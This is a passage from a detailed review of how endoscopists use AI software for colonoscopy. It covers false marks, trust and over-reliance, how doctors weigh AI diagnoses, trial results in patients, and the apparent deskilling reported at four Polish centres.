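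How long a mark lasts can help doctors judge whether it is correct, because false marks tend to be brief. In the Costa Rican recordings, about 92% of false marks disappeared within half a second. Suppose the same was true in Shanghai, and that 90% of the correct marks lasted longer than that. The longer marks would then include 54 correct and about 68 false ones, so 44% would be correct. The shorter marks would include 6 correct and about 749 false ones, so less than 1% would be correct. The 90% figure is only illustrative, but the result for longer marks roughly matches the Singapore data, where about half of the lasting marks led to a removal.

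An endoscopist who ignores flashes and inspects the boxes that stay would lose only 6 of the 60 correct marks in this example. But those six could be especially important, because they may mark subtle lesions, which the doctor is least likely to notice unprompted. The software's score for a subtle lesion is more likely to hover around the threshold, so the box may flicker on and off.

### How a correct mark comes to be dismissed

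A mark may disappear too quickly for the endoscopist to use it. Chung and colleagues argue that endoscopists will probably overlook boxes that last less than about 0.1 seconds. They also cite guidance that an endoscopist needs at least one to two seconds to judge what type of lesion is on the screen. The Shanghai clip experiment suggests that people notice some very short marks, since false marks lasting a median of 0.033 seconds still drew the viewer's gaze in 49% of viewings. But the box had usually gone by the time the viewer looked, so the viewer had to work out what it had surrounded.

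A longer mark can still appear before the endoscopist can recognise the lesion. AGA's *Strengths and weaknesses of an AI polyp detection program* reports that software recognised more than 80% of lesions sooner than human endoscopists did. At that moment the lesion may be small and far from the camera. Lei and colleagues show an example in which the box surrounded a distant patch that was faintly raised and slightly different in colour. The endoscopist moved closer, found a polyp and removed it, and the pathologist identified an adenoma. A sceptical endoscopist might have assumed the patch was a fold and moved on.

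Lei and colleagues blame the display for some of this scepticism. When endoscopists search unaided, they recognise some polyps at once and suspect others, which they approach to check. They don't count suspicions that prove wrong as errors. CADe draws the same box around an obvious polyp and a doubtful one, so each false alarm feels like a mistake by the machine. Lei and colleagues base this argument on clinical experience. Their experiment compared labels on photographs and did not test how endoscopists respond to boxes.

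#### After many false marks

Campion and colleagues describe two ways in which false marks can affect the response to a later correct one. In alarm fatigue, people respond more slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that has gone off many times. In algorithm aversion, people lose confidence in software after seeing it make a mistake, and tend to judge it more harshly than they would a person who made the same mistake. Experts may discount later advice more than novices do, even when that advice is correct.

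Endoscopists may ignore correct marks because of alarm fatigue, which should ease with rest, or because they have lost confidence in the marks, which should last. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* reports data from Montreal in which the benefit of CADe disappeared from the fourth examination of the day onwards. This pattern fits fatigue better, because if the endoscopists had stopped believing the marks altogether, the early examinations should have shown no gain either.

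The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers did not record how doctors responded to individual marks. CADe helped doctors find 0.27 more adenomas per colonoscopy early in the day and 0.11 more later. This drop may be partly due to chance, because the confidence interval for the later figure (−0.09 to 0.31) includes the earlier one.

In the Seoul comparison of two versions of the same software, detection among endoscopists with an ADR below 40% was about the same with the prototype, which drew many false marks, as with no software. It was 22% higher in relative terms with the later version, which drew fewer false marks. These doctors may have ignored the prototype's marks and otherwise searched as usual, although the later version's better training could also explain the difference.

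Among endoscopists with an ADR above 40%, detection was 9% lower with the prototype than without software (confidence interval 19% lower to 1% higher). If that drop is real, ignored marks alone can't explain it.

#### Lesions that seem unimportant

Sometimes the doctor sees the marked lesion and decides to leave it. Researchers who studied experienced community endoscopists suggested that some ignore marked lesions that are small, hard to identify as adenomas or seem clinically unimportant, according to MDedge. They offered this as a possible reason for a limited benefit but did not measure it.

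An endoscopist may be right to leave a marked growth in place. If it is a tiny hyperplastic polyp near the end of the bowel, the patient avoids a needless removal. But if the endoscopist has mistaken an adenoma for a hyperplastic polyp, the patient keeps a growth that the software correctly marked. A detection rate calculated from removed tissue doesn't distinguish these cases, because neither patient has an adenoma on record.

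Pride may also lead endoscopists to ignore correct marks. A commentator quoted by MDedge describes endoscopists who ask why they need a machine's help and then keep trying to overrule it. The same article raises the opposite risk, that doctors who expect the device to help will look less carefully.

### Interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists

Barkun and colleagues asked doctors directly how they use the software. They interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists with experience of CADe, for 30 to 45 minutes each, and distinguish three kinds of trust in what they heard:

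- Performance trust is the belief that the software can find polyps that matter.
- Process trust is the belief that it fits into the doctor's work. False marks undermine this, and some interviewees said that they made the examination more tiring.
- Prospective trust is the expectation that later versions will be better. It kept some doctors using a system whose present performance they doubted, though Barkun and colleagues suspect that a few simply didn't want to seem opposed to progress.

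They argue that trust determines how much of the search a doctor delegates to the software, and they describe three levels. Under primary delegation, the doctor treats a mark as the first evidence of a polyp and responds at once. Under supervisory delegation, the doctor leads the search and uses the software as a backup. Under minimal delegation, the doctor ignores the software or leaves it off. None of the 13 doctors relied on the software alone to find polyps.

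Early-career doctors delegated the most to CADe, which they described as extra eyes. They often responded to every mark and reported no sense of overload. Mid-career doctors mostly used it as a safety net. After a fairly long adjustment, they had learned to ignore false marks and consulted the software selectively, for example to revisit an uncertain area or to find a polyp they had lost sight of. Most late-career doctors had stopped using it. They said it rarely showed them a polyp they had overlooked, and that they had to attend to each distracting mark before they could dismiss it. Several tried the software again every few months and still found it disruptive.

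The mid-career approach carries the most obvious risk of dismissing correct marks, because these doctors see the boxes and choose which ones to follow. Doctors who switch the software off also lose its correct marks, but without seeing or judging them.

The late-career doctors' impression is understandable even if the software would help them. In the pooled trials, CADe added about one adenoma per five examinations. At 20 false marks per examination, a doctor would see about 100 false marks for each additional adenoma, which would usually be tiny. Doctors also can't know which adenomas they would have missed without the software, and when they wrongly dismiss a correct mark, it looks to them like another false alarm. Using the software can therefore increase their distrust, though better feedback might correct it.

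Barkun and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They interviewed thirteen people, chosen deliberately and divided among three career stages, which is too few to show how common each pattern is. Two interviewees, both mainly researchers, did not fit the pattern. The interviews record what doctors say they do, and Barkun and colleagues did not compare these accounts with recordings or individual detection rates. They suggest that late-career doctors find the software harder to absorb partly because flexible thinking declines with age, but they took this idea from general psychology and did not test the interviewees' thinking.

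The career pattern may not hold everywhere. In the Veterans study, the gain in adenoma detection did not vary with the endoscopist's years of experience, according to GI & Hepatology News. If most late-career doctors in the Veterans system had given up on the software, their gain should have been smaller.

### Enthusiastic doctors without a gain

At Stanford, where GI Genius had not raised the ADR, distrust was rare. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues surveyed the 24 endoscopists who had taken part in the trial (*Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, 2024). Twenty-two responded before they learned the result, and 21 answered a second survey afterwards. The team then interviewed 11 of them.

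In the first survey, 86% of respondents recalled being enthusiastic about AI in endoscopy before they tried the software, and 90% were enthusiastic after using it. The share who trusted GI Genius to detect polyps on the screen rose from 50% to 81%, although the group was so small that this change could be due to chance. Almost three-quarters wanted the software for all their colonoscopies. Watkins and colleagues conclude that neither mistrust nor a lack of enthusiasm explains the null result.

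That conclusion is convincing about general attitudes, but a doctor can like the software and still wrongly dismiss a particular box. In the second survey, 7 of the 21 endoscopists agreed that the boxes may have appeared so often that their colleagues ignored them, while 11 disagreed. Four agreed that endoscopists had almost always decided that the marked bumps were not polyps. Wrongly dismissed boxes also came up in the interviews.

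Watkins and colleagues suggest that doctors may have dismissed correct marks without examining them properly, or looked at a marked lesion and wrongly judged it harmless. But the most widely supported explanation, backed by 13 of the 21, was that the software had not identified many polyps that the doctors would have missed. These are opinions about colleagues' behaviour, and reviewing recordings would be a better test.

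The endoscopists also disagreed about how the software had affected their technique. In the first survey, ten thought it had made them concentrate on exposing the bowel wall better. In the second, six thought it might have led endoscopists to try less hard to expose it. This view was more common among those with the highest ADRs, but that may be a coincidence, given how many questions there were and how few people answered them.

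The survey has other limits. Because the researchers sent no questionnaires before the trial, the endoscopists had to remember their earlier views. All of them worked in one academic department. Ladabaum has consulted for Medtronic, which sells GI Genius.

### How often doctors switch the software on

The Stanford endoscopists had the software running in 97% of the trial's examinations, though 12 of them muted the sound. In *Performance and attitudes toward real-time computer-aided polyp detection during colonoscopy*, Nehme, Coronel and colleagues studied a large cancer centre in Texas where endoscopists chose whether to activate CADe. According to MDedge, the endoscopists there activated it in only half of the cases.

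| Setting | How often the software was on | Complaints about false marks | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | In 97% of examinations | 43% found the false boxes bothersome | ADR 40.1% with CADe, 41.8% without |
| Texas cancer centre | In about half of examinations | 82% were concerned about too many false marks | No improvement among endoscopists with high starting rates |
| Veterans facilities | About three-quarters of respondents used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations | 50% thought there were too many | ADR rose by 4.9 points relative to other facilities |

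The surveys asked different questions, so the percentages of complaints are not strictly comparable. In the Texas survey, besides the 82% who were concerned about false marks, 59% were concerned about distraction, and Rex reports in *Another real world U.S. trial of computer aided detection fails to impress* that 47% mentioned longer procedures. These percentages are consistent with 14, 10 and 8 people out of 17, so the survey may also have been very small.

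Leaving the software off reduces its average benefit. If CADe raises the ADR by six points when it is running and doctors activate it in half of their examinations, the hospital's overall ADR rises by three points. This could explain part of a weak result like the one in Texas, but not the result at Stanford, where the software was almost always on. Barkun and colleagues' proposal that voluntary use explains the gap between trials and routine care therefore fits only some hospitals.

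Comparing examinations with and without the software can also mislead if doctors choose when to use it. An endoscopist might switch it on for patients who seem likely to have polyps, or towards the end of a tiring day. These habits would distort the comparison in opposite directions.

The Veterans survey shows that doctors can dislike the software's false marks and still keep it on. Nearly 78% of the 124 respondents liked using it despite the false marks, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. The study included 269 endoscopists at the equipped facilities, so probably fewer than half answered, and those who disliked the software may have been less likely to reply. The Veterans Health Administration used the survey and the detection results in deciding to buy devices for all its facilities.

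Doctors' own impressions are a poor guide to whether the software helps them. Calafiore reports that in the Veterans survey, 40% of respondents saw no effect on their ADR, 46% saw a slight improvement and 2.4% saw a marked one, although the ADR at their facilities rose clearly. At Stanford, 38% thought the software had improved their lesion detection, but the group's results showed no gain. An endoscopist who decides from personal experience whether to leave CADe on could easily make the wrong choice in either direction.

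## Do endoscopists follow the AI's verdict on what a lesion is?

Endoscopists' reliance on AI is easier to measure when the software classifies a lesion than when it only marks one, because if the endoscopist dismisses a mark, the pathologist gets no tissue to examine. In most diagnosis experiments, a pathologist has already identified the lesion, and the endoscopist diagnoses it once without the AI and once with it. Researchers can then count each changed answer as a correction or a new mistake.

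Doctors over-rely on the AI when they abandon a correct diagnosis for its wrong one, and under-rely on it when they keep a wrong diagnosis even though the AI's is correct. Nearly all the data on how often these errors occur come from doctors looking at recorded videos, where no patient's treatment depended on the diagnosis.

### 21 endoscopists and 504 lesions

In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues showed 504 clips from real colonoscopies, each of one lesion, to 21 endoscopists in Austria, Israel, Japan, Portugal and Spain. Ten were experts with at least five years of experience, and the other eleven had done fewer than 500 colonoscopies.

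In the first session, GI Genius drew a box around the lesion but gave no diagnosis. The endoscopists chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. The researchers later grouped these diagnoses as adenoma (including cancer), non-adenoma or uncertain. In the second session, at least two weeks after the first, the endoscopists saw the same clips with a CADx label added. The label could change from frame to frame, and sometimes it showed only that the software had no prediction. This time the endoscopists also reported their impression of the AI's overall diagnosis and its level of confidence. They were never told whether their answers were right.

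The endoscopists diagnosed 76.8% of lesions correctly without the AI's label and 80.2% with it. The paper's figures imply that they switched to the AI's diagnosis in about 69% of the 1,524 cases in which their first diagnosis differed from it.

Reverberi and colleagues measured the effect of correct and wrong advice in odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.48 times as high in the second session when the AI was right, and fell by a factor of 1.85 when the AI was wrong. If an endoscopist had a 50% chance of diagnosing a lesion correctly unaided, correct advice would raise that chance to 78% and wrong advice would lower it to 35%.

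The researchers conclude that endoscopists can tell good advice from bad, and that using the AI was effective and safe. But their test of safety was lenient, because they had decided in advance to accept a fall of up to 70% in the odds of a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong. If endoscopists would otherwise be right 50% of the time, that would allow a drop to 23%.

Another weakness is that everyone worked without the label first. If endoscopists did better on a second viewing regardless of the label, the results would overstate the benefit of correct advice and understate the harm from wrong advice. Suppose the second viewing alone raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 37%, enough to go from 50% to 58% correct. Endoscopists who followed correct and wrong advice equally would then have produced the same two figures, 3.48 and 1.85. An improvement that large is unlikely without feedback,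 but a smaller one could explain part of the difference between the figures. The study could have measured this improvement with a control group that watched the clips twice without the label.

The paper also reports that doctors with AI outperformed both doctors alone and the AI alone. The comparison with the AI alone depends on how unclear output is counted. The AI was right in 84.9% of the cases where endoscopists could read a definite diagnosis from its output, but in only 72.9% of all cases if every unclear one counts as an error. When an algorithm interpreted the output, the figures were 84.5% and 79.3%. Doctors with AI were right in 80.2% of cases, which is higher only if a missing diagnosis counts as a wrong one. Counting that way is reasonable, since somebody has to decide what to do about every polyp, but the result doesn't show that doctors improved on the diagnoses the AI did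 give.

### Do doctors weigh advice as Bayes' rule would?

Reverberi and colleagues argue that the endoscopists combined their own judgement with the AI's roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × strength of the advice

The odds here are the odds that a lesion is an adenoma. The strength of an "adenoma" label is how many times more likely the AI is to give it to an adenoma than to another lesion.

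Suppose an endoscopist thinks, with low confidence, that a polyp is not an adenoma. Low-confidence diagnoses in the first session were right 68.5% of the time, so the chance of an adenoma is 31.5% and the odds are 0.315 / 0.685 = 0.46. The AI then labels the polyp an adenoma and seems highly confident. Diagnoses of that kind were right 86.3% of the time. If the AI errs equally often on adenomas and other lesions, the strength of the label is 0.863 / 0.137 = 6.3. The new odds are

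0.46 × 6.3 = 2.9

which is a 74% chance of an adenoma, so the endoscopist should switch. With a very confident endoscopist (right 85.3% of the time) and an AI that seemed unsure (right 71.8%), the chance of an adenoma would rise only to about 30%, and the endoscopist should keep the first answer. Both calculations assume that the endoscopist and the AI make their mistakes independently.

The endoscopists' behaviour went in the direction that this calculation predicts:

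| Confidence | Endoscopist's first diagnosis correct | Switched to the AI's diagnosis, by own first confidence | AI's diagnosis correct | Switched to the AI's diagnosis, by how sure the AI seemed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64% | 70% | 67% | 28% |
| Low | 69% | 74% | 72% | 44% |
| High | 81% | 67% | 86% | 83% |
| Very high | 85% | 60% | 91% | 89% |

The switching rates are percentages of all cases where the endoscopist's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Whether endoscopists switched depended heavily on how sure the AI seemed and only slightly on how sure they had been themselves. Even those who had been very confident switched 60% of the time.

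This is good evidence that endoscopists take reliability into account, but weaker evidence that they follow Bayes' rule. A doctor who went with whichever opinion seemed more certain, their own or the AI's, would produce much the same pattern, and the researchers did not test whether the changes were the size Bayes' rule predicts. The endoscopists also rated the AI's certainty in the same session as they gave their final answers. Some may have rated it higher because they had just agreed with the AI, which would exaggerate the effect in the last column.

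The software displayed no confidence score, so the endoscopists had to infer its confidence from the label. They judged confidence to be higher when the label stayed the same and lower when the software often gave no prediction. These cues helped because they were related to accuracy, so they would not help if an AI's label stayed just as steady when it was wrong.

### Why doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone

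In Barrett's oesophagus, an abnormal lining replaces the normal lining of the lower oesophagus and can develop into cancer. The early growths, called neoplasia, are flat or barely raised, and endoscopists often miss them. *Influence of artificial intelligence on the diagnostic performance of endoscopists* (Meinikheim, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 endoscopists on 96 videos, 51 of which showed neoplasia. The AI classified each video and laid a coloured heat map over suspicious areas. A diagnosis of neoplasia counted as correct only if the endoscopist also placed a biopsy spot on the neoplasia.

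The AI alone was right on 81.3% of the videos. The six Barrett's experts were right on 71.5% without it and 72.7% with it. For the 16 non-experts, the benefit depended on the viewing order. When they assessed a video unaided and then watched it again with the AI, their accuracy rose from 68.6% to 75.5%. When they watched with the AI first, their accuracy was 67.5% with it and 67.1% when they watched again without it.

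Two features of the study make it hard to tell whether doctors use AI better if they form their own opinion first. There was no break between the two viewings, so endoscopists who started with the AI could remember its heat map when they watched again without it. The AI also did worse on the videos that the endoscopists first saw with it, classifying 38 of 49 correctly, compared with 40 of 47 in the other half.

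Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, reanalysed the trial to find out why the doctors fell short of the AI. Their counts cover the half in which the AI came second. (They describe four experts and 18 non-experts, but the counts fit the original six and 16.)

| First answer | AI | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
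|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 629 | 11 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 | 154 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 | 79 |

The endoscopists were right in 710 of 1,034 assessments before seeing the AI's output and in 770 afterwards, while the AI was right in 880. The remaining gap is mainly due to 154 cases in which endoscopists kept a wrong answer although the AI's was right. They lost only 20 correct answers by over-relying on the AI, so without those errors they would still have had 90 fewer correct answers than the AI.

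Roser and colleagues report that endoscopists disregarded correct AI advice in 16% of all cases and that over-reliance occurred in 1.9%. Over-reliance looks rare here partly because the AI was seldom wrong. Endoscopists corrected 36% of their mistakes when the AI was right (86 of 240) and gave up 29% of their correct answers when it was wrong (20 of 70). These rates are too close to show that the endoscopists could tell good advice from bad. The second rate is also very imprecise, because the AI was wrong on only seven videos in this half of the trial.

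According to the table, endoscopists abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI supported in 11 of 640 cases, or less than 2%. Those 11 cases made up 9% of the 122 changed answers. The abstract mistakenly reports this 9% as the share of initially correct diagnoses that endoscopists changed to wrong ones.

The paper attributes the disregarded advice to algorithm aversion, but in some cases the endoscopist may have considered the AI's output fairly and still disagreed, or recognised neoplasia but put the biopsy spot in the wrong place. In a survey, participants rated the AI's predictions as fairly trustworthy. When interviewers asked why they had disregarded the AI's advice, participants often could not give a specific reason beyond a sense that it "did not feel right".

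The paper also suggests that "blind trust" would have led to about 16% more correct assessments. That figure counts the 165 cases that endoscopists got wrong and the AI got right, but leaves out the 55 that they got right and the AI got wrong. Following the AI every time would have added a net 110 correct assessments, or about 11 percentage points.

#### The role of confidence

Endoscopists changed their answers mostly when they were unsure. On a scale from 0 to 9, their confidence before a change averaged 3.44 when they went from wrong to right and 2.80 when they went from right to wrong. By comparison, they rated their confidence at 5 or higher in 63% of all unaided assessments. After the change, average confidence rose to 4.23 for corrections and 3.77 for new errors. The rise for new errors could be due to chance, since there were only 31 cases, but there is no sign that endoscopists felt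 less sure after switching to a wrong answer.

An unsteady heat map was a better warning sign. The heat map had stayed on the screen without a break for more than three seconds in 82% of the successful corrections, but in only 37.5% of the changes for the worse. This fits Reverberi and colleagues' finding that steady labels on polyps were more persuasive and more often correct.

### Does wrong advice harm more than correct advice helps?

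Two other experiments allow the same comparison. In *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (Van der Zander, 2024), 23 endoscopists diagnosed 60 polyps, seeing each one again immediately afterwards with the AI's prediction, "benign" or "premalignant". Their accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%. They initially disagreed with the AI 501 times and switched to its diagnosis in 183 of those cases.

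In 48.7% of the disagreements, the endoscopists either accepted a correct prediction or rejected a wrong one. The paper describes such appropriate trust as common, but the rate is about what they would have achieved by choosing at random. If the endoscopists changed answers only when they disagreed with the AI, the rise in accuracy implies that the AI was right in about 358 of the 501 disagreements, so always following it would have been right 71% of the time.

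Thijssen, Schreuder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the trust in artificial intelligence by endoscopists for the optical diagnosis*, asked 78 endoscopists to identify early bowel cancers in 35 videos, each shown first without and then with an AI diagnosis. Unknown to the participants, the AI was simulated, which let the researchers decide how often it would be wrong. With the AI diagnosis, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 73.7%. Endoscopists gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI diagnosis in 4.7% of cases and kept a wrong answer despite a correct AI diagnosis in 10.7%. The study appeared in full as *Evaluating the human-artificial intelligence interaction in optical diagnosis of early colorectal carcinoma* (2026).

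| Experiment | Own mistakes corrected when the AI was right | Correct answers given up when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Zander, polyps | About 40% | About 29% |
| Roser and colleagues, Barrett's oesophagus | 36% | 29% |
| Thijssen and colleagues, early bowel cancer | About 40% | About 35% |

The first and last rows are estimated from the published totals. Both estimates assume that endoscopists rarely changed an answer that the AI supported, and the last also assumes that the 35 videos contained the same share of cancers as the full test. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little, but in all three experiments endoscopists followed correct advice only slightly more readily than wrong advice.

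A wrong diagnosis therefore does nearly as much harm, each time it contradicts a correct answer, as a correct one does good when it contradicts a mistake. The doctors still gained overall because the AI was more often right than they were. If doctors follow the AI in the same fraction *f* of disagreements whether it is right or wrong, then

gain in accuracy = *f* × (AI's accuracy − doctor's unaided accuracy)

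In the Barrett's data, the AI was 16.4 points more accurate than the endoscopists. With *f* at about 0.35, the formula predicts a gain of 5.7 points, and the actual gain was 5.8. The formula also predicts that a doctor who is more accurate than the AI will become less accurate when using it, unless that doctor is good at spotting the AI's mistakes.

The gain from following the AI also depends on how common neoplasia is among the patients. More than half of the Barrett's videos showed neoplasia, which is much rarer in routine check-ups. The AI was much better than unaided non-experts at recognising neoplasia (92% compared with about 71%) but only slightly better at recognising its absence (69% compared with about 64%). Where nearly all patients are free of neoplasia, the AI's lead in overall accuracy would be smaller, and so would the gain from following it.

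Counting correct answers also treats all mistakes as equal, whether they lead a doctor to remove a harmless polyp or to leave an adenoma in place. In the experiment on early bowel cancer, doctors' diagnoses became more accurate after they saw the AI's diagnosis, but their treatment choices did not. Of those choices, 67.6% were correct before and 66.8% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

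#### Answering before or after the AI

The endoscopists in the 504-lesion experiment followed the AI in about 69% of disagreements, roughly twice as often as van der Zander's participants. Timing may be one reason. To follow the AI, van der Zander's participants had to openly abandon an answer they had given moments earlier. Those in the 504-lesion experiment answered again after two weeks and hundreds of clips, so they had probably forgotten most of their first answers and were making a fresh judgement with the label in view. Some of them would also have changed their answers without any AI.

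If timing is the reason, doctors may rely on the AI more in a live examination than most of these experiments suggest, because the label can appear before they have made up their minds. MedPath's *Optical Diagnosis of Neoplasia Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned trial that will delay the AI's suggestion.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment in which wrong advice made radiologists much less accurate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The effect may not be the same size in endoscopy, because radiologists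 choose among several categories of suspicion, and that choice may be easier to shift than one between adenoma and non-adenoma.

There are no comparable figures for endoscopic ultrasound, which is used to examine the deeper layers of the gut wall. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions* found no study designed to measure whether wrong AI advice leads doctors to change a correct diagnosis of a growth beneath the gut lining.

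### Experts and beginners

Less experienced endoscopists usually gain more from the AI's diagnosis. In the 504-lesion experiment, it raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 61% among non-experts and 15% among experts. Non-experts with the AI's diagnosis did about as well as experts without it. The formula predicts the smaller gain among experts, who were already nearly as accurate as the AI.

When the AI was wrong, the experts' odds of a correct diagnosis fell by 55%, compared with 37% among non-experts. Reverberi and colleagues attribute the larger drop among experts to caution. The experts were more willing to accept a wrong "adenoma" label, which in a real examination would usually mean removing a polyp that could have been left in place.

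In the Barrett's data, non-experts corrected 38% of their mistakes when the AI was right (70 of 183), while experts corrected 28% (16 of 57). When the AI was wrong, non-experts gave up 29% of their correct answers and experts gave up 28%, although the experts' figure is based on only 18 cases. Experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right, which may have made them less likely to accept correct advice.

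In the study of early bowel cancers, by contrast, endoscopists who saw at least ten of the earliest invasive cancers a year, or who used several advanced removal techniques, were less likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. Under-reliance did not vary with such characteristics, but it was lower among endoscopists who had scored well in a test before the experiment. Specific knowledge of the lesion may therefore protect doctors better than general experience. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, also found that weaker readers were more vulnerable to wrong AI feedback, which lowered accuracy by 9.6 points among students and 4.8 points among all participants. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points in both groups.

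Experts can improve a great deal when the AI finds many more lesions than they do. In *Impact of interaction between an artificial intelligence endoscopic support system and endoscopists* (Mizutani, Tsuji and colleagues, 2025), 14 expert and 12 non-expert endoscopists in Japan reviewed 500 still images of the stomach, 150 of which showed a neoplastic lesion. The AI alone found 91.4% of the lesions. Experts found 66.4% without it and 83.5% with it, while non-experts found 60.7% without it and 80.3% with it. Neither group marked more normal images as abnormal with the AI.

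Both groups therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between themselves and the AI, while the endoscopists in the Barrett's trial closed about a third. The task may explain the difference. The stomach images were sharp stills with a box around the suspicious area, and a box can reveal a lesion that the endoscopist had overlooked. Endoscopists probably accept such a correction more easily than they change their minds about something they have already examined. Everyone also saw the images without the AI first, so familiarity may have added to the gain.

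Endoscopists may benefit most from AI advice when they are unsure of a diagnosis. In *White Light, Magnifying Endoscopy, Endocytoscopy, and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis* (2025), ten endoscopists diagnosed 660 images of bowel lesions. In 270 cases, an endoscopist had low confidence with ordinary white light and high confidence with AI. With AI, the diagnosis changed from wrong to right in 35 of these cases and from right to wrong in five. In another ten, the diagnosis stayed wrong but the endoscopist became highly confident in it. These figures leave out cases in which the endoscopist still lacked high confidence with AI, so they probably overstate how well such advice works in general.

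### Results in patients

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence versus AI Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 467 patients at one academic hospital. In one group, the AI alone diagnosed each tiny polyp. In the other, the endoscopist saw the AI's diagnosis before making the final one. Pathologists later established what the polyps were.

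The AI alone correctly classified 77.2% of 158 polyps, and doctors with AI correctly classified 72.1% of 179. A standard confidence interval calculated from the polyp counts puts the difference between 4 points in the doctors' favour and 14 points in the AI's. Sensitivity was almost the same (84.8% for the AI alone and 83.6% for doctors with AI), as was specificity (64.4% and 63.8%).

Part of the five-point difference probably arose because the AI-only group had a higher proportion of adenomas. The published figures imply that about 71% of its polyps were adenomas, compared with 61% in the other group. Both the AI and the doctors were better at recognising adenomas than other polyps, so this imbalance alone would give the AI a lead of about two points.

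The trial therefore gives no evidence that a doctor's judgement improved on the AI's diagnosis of tiny polyps, though a doctor was still needed to find each polyp and hold it in view. No group worked without the AI, so the trial can't show whether it helped the doctors. They gave only one answer, after seeing the AI's, so we also don't know how often they changed their minds.

The AI did clearly better on one practical outcome, the choice of when a patient should return, which depends partly on the number and type of polyps. The interval based on the AI's diagnoses matched the one based on pathology in 91.5% of cases, compared with 82.1% for doctors with AI. But in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, a commentary on the trial, Rex considers this an artefact. The doctors could diagnose a sessile serrated lesion,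 which often led them to choose too short an interval. The AI avoided this mistake because it lacked that category. According to Rex, neither doctors nor any CADx program can reliably tell tiny serrated lesions from hyperplastic polyps.

Other studies in patients have found little benefit from adding the AI's diagnosis to the doctor's. *Artificial Intelligence for Real-Time Prediction of the Histology of Colorectal Polyps* (Rex, Bhavsar-Burke and colleagues, 2024) found that CADx did not raise general endoscopists' sensitivity and raised their specificity only slightly. Among 743 tiny polyps near the end of the bowel, the doctors could have left 49.5% in place with CADx and 47.9% without it. Van der Zander, Schreuder and colleagues (2024) compared two CADx systems live and found that endoscopists did slightly, but not statistically significantly, better after seeing both systems' diagnoses.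 GI & Hepatology News reports that CADx did not outperform expert endoscopists in the CADLY2 trial.

One hope for CADx is that doctors could remove a tiny polyp and discard it without paying for a pathologist to examine it. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2026) calls the practical value of CADx questionable because it has not shown a benefit for this use. The systems in that study also often gave no prediction, which left the doctor with no advice to follow or reject.

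## Do endoscopists find less without AI after months of using it?

After experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres began using AI on some days, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients on the days they worked without it. This is the best-known evidence that using CADe weakens doctors' unaided performance. Researchers in Japan and Norway found no such decline. In a second Polish study, endoscopists who had trained with AI found more adenomas without it than colleagues who had trained conventionally. None of these studies randomly assigned some doctors to use AI and others never to use it, so other differences could explain each result.

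### The fall at four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres that had joined ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in screening colonoscopy. The centres installed the ENDO-AID system between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically according to a random assignment of examination dates. The same setting applied to diagnostic colonoscopies, such as those for symptoms or earlier polyps.

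The team used records of these diagnostic examinations to compare those done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in roughly the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, so that doctors had time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

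The ADR without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The missing adenomas therefore seem to have been the less dangerous kind, but advanced adenomas were so rare that the confidence interval for the change extends to about half the original rate in either direction, so a serious loss is still possible.

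Much of the fall came from the five female endoscopists, whose ADR dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male endoscopists' ADR fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's ADR had fallen by only as much as the men's, the overall drop would have been 2.8 points instead of 6.0. This gap may be due to chance, because the researchers compared many subgroups and there is no obvious reason why AI should affect female endoscopists more.

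The centres with the highest initial ADRs also fell furthest. The published counts give these figures:

| Centre | ADR before AI arrived | ADR without AI afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 points |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |

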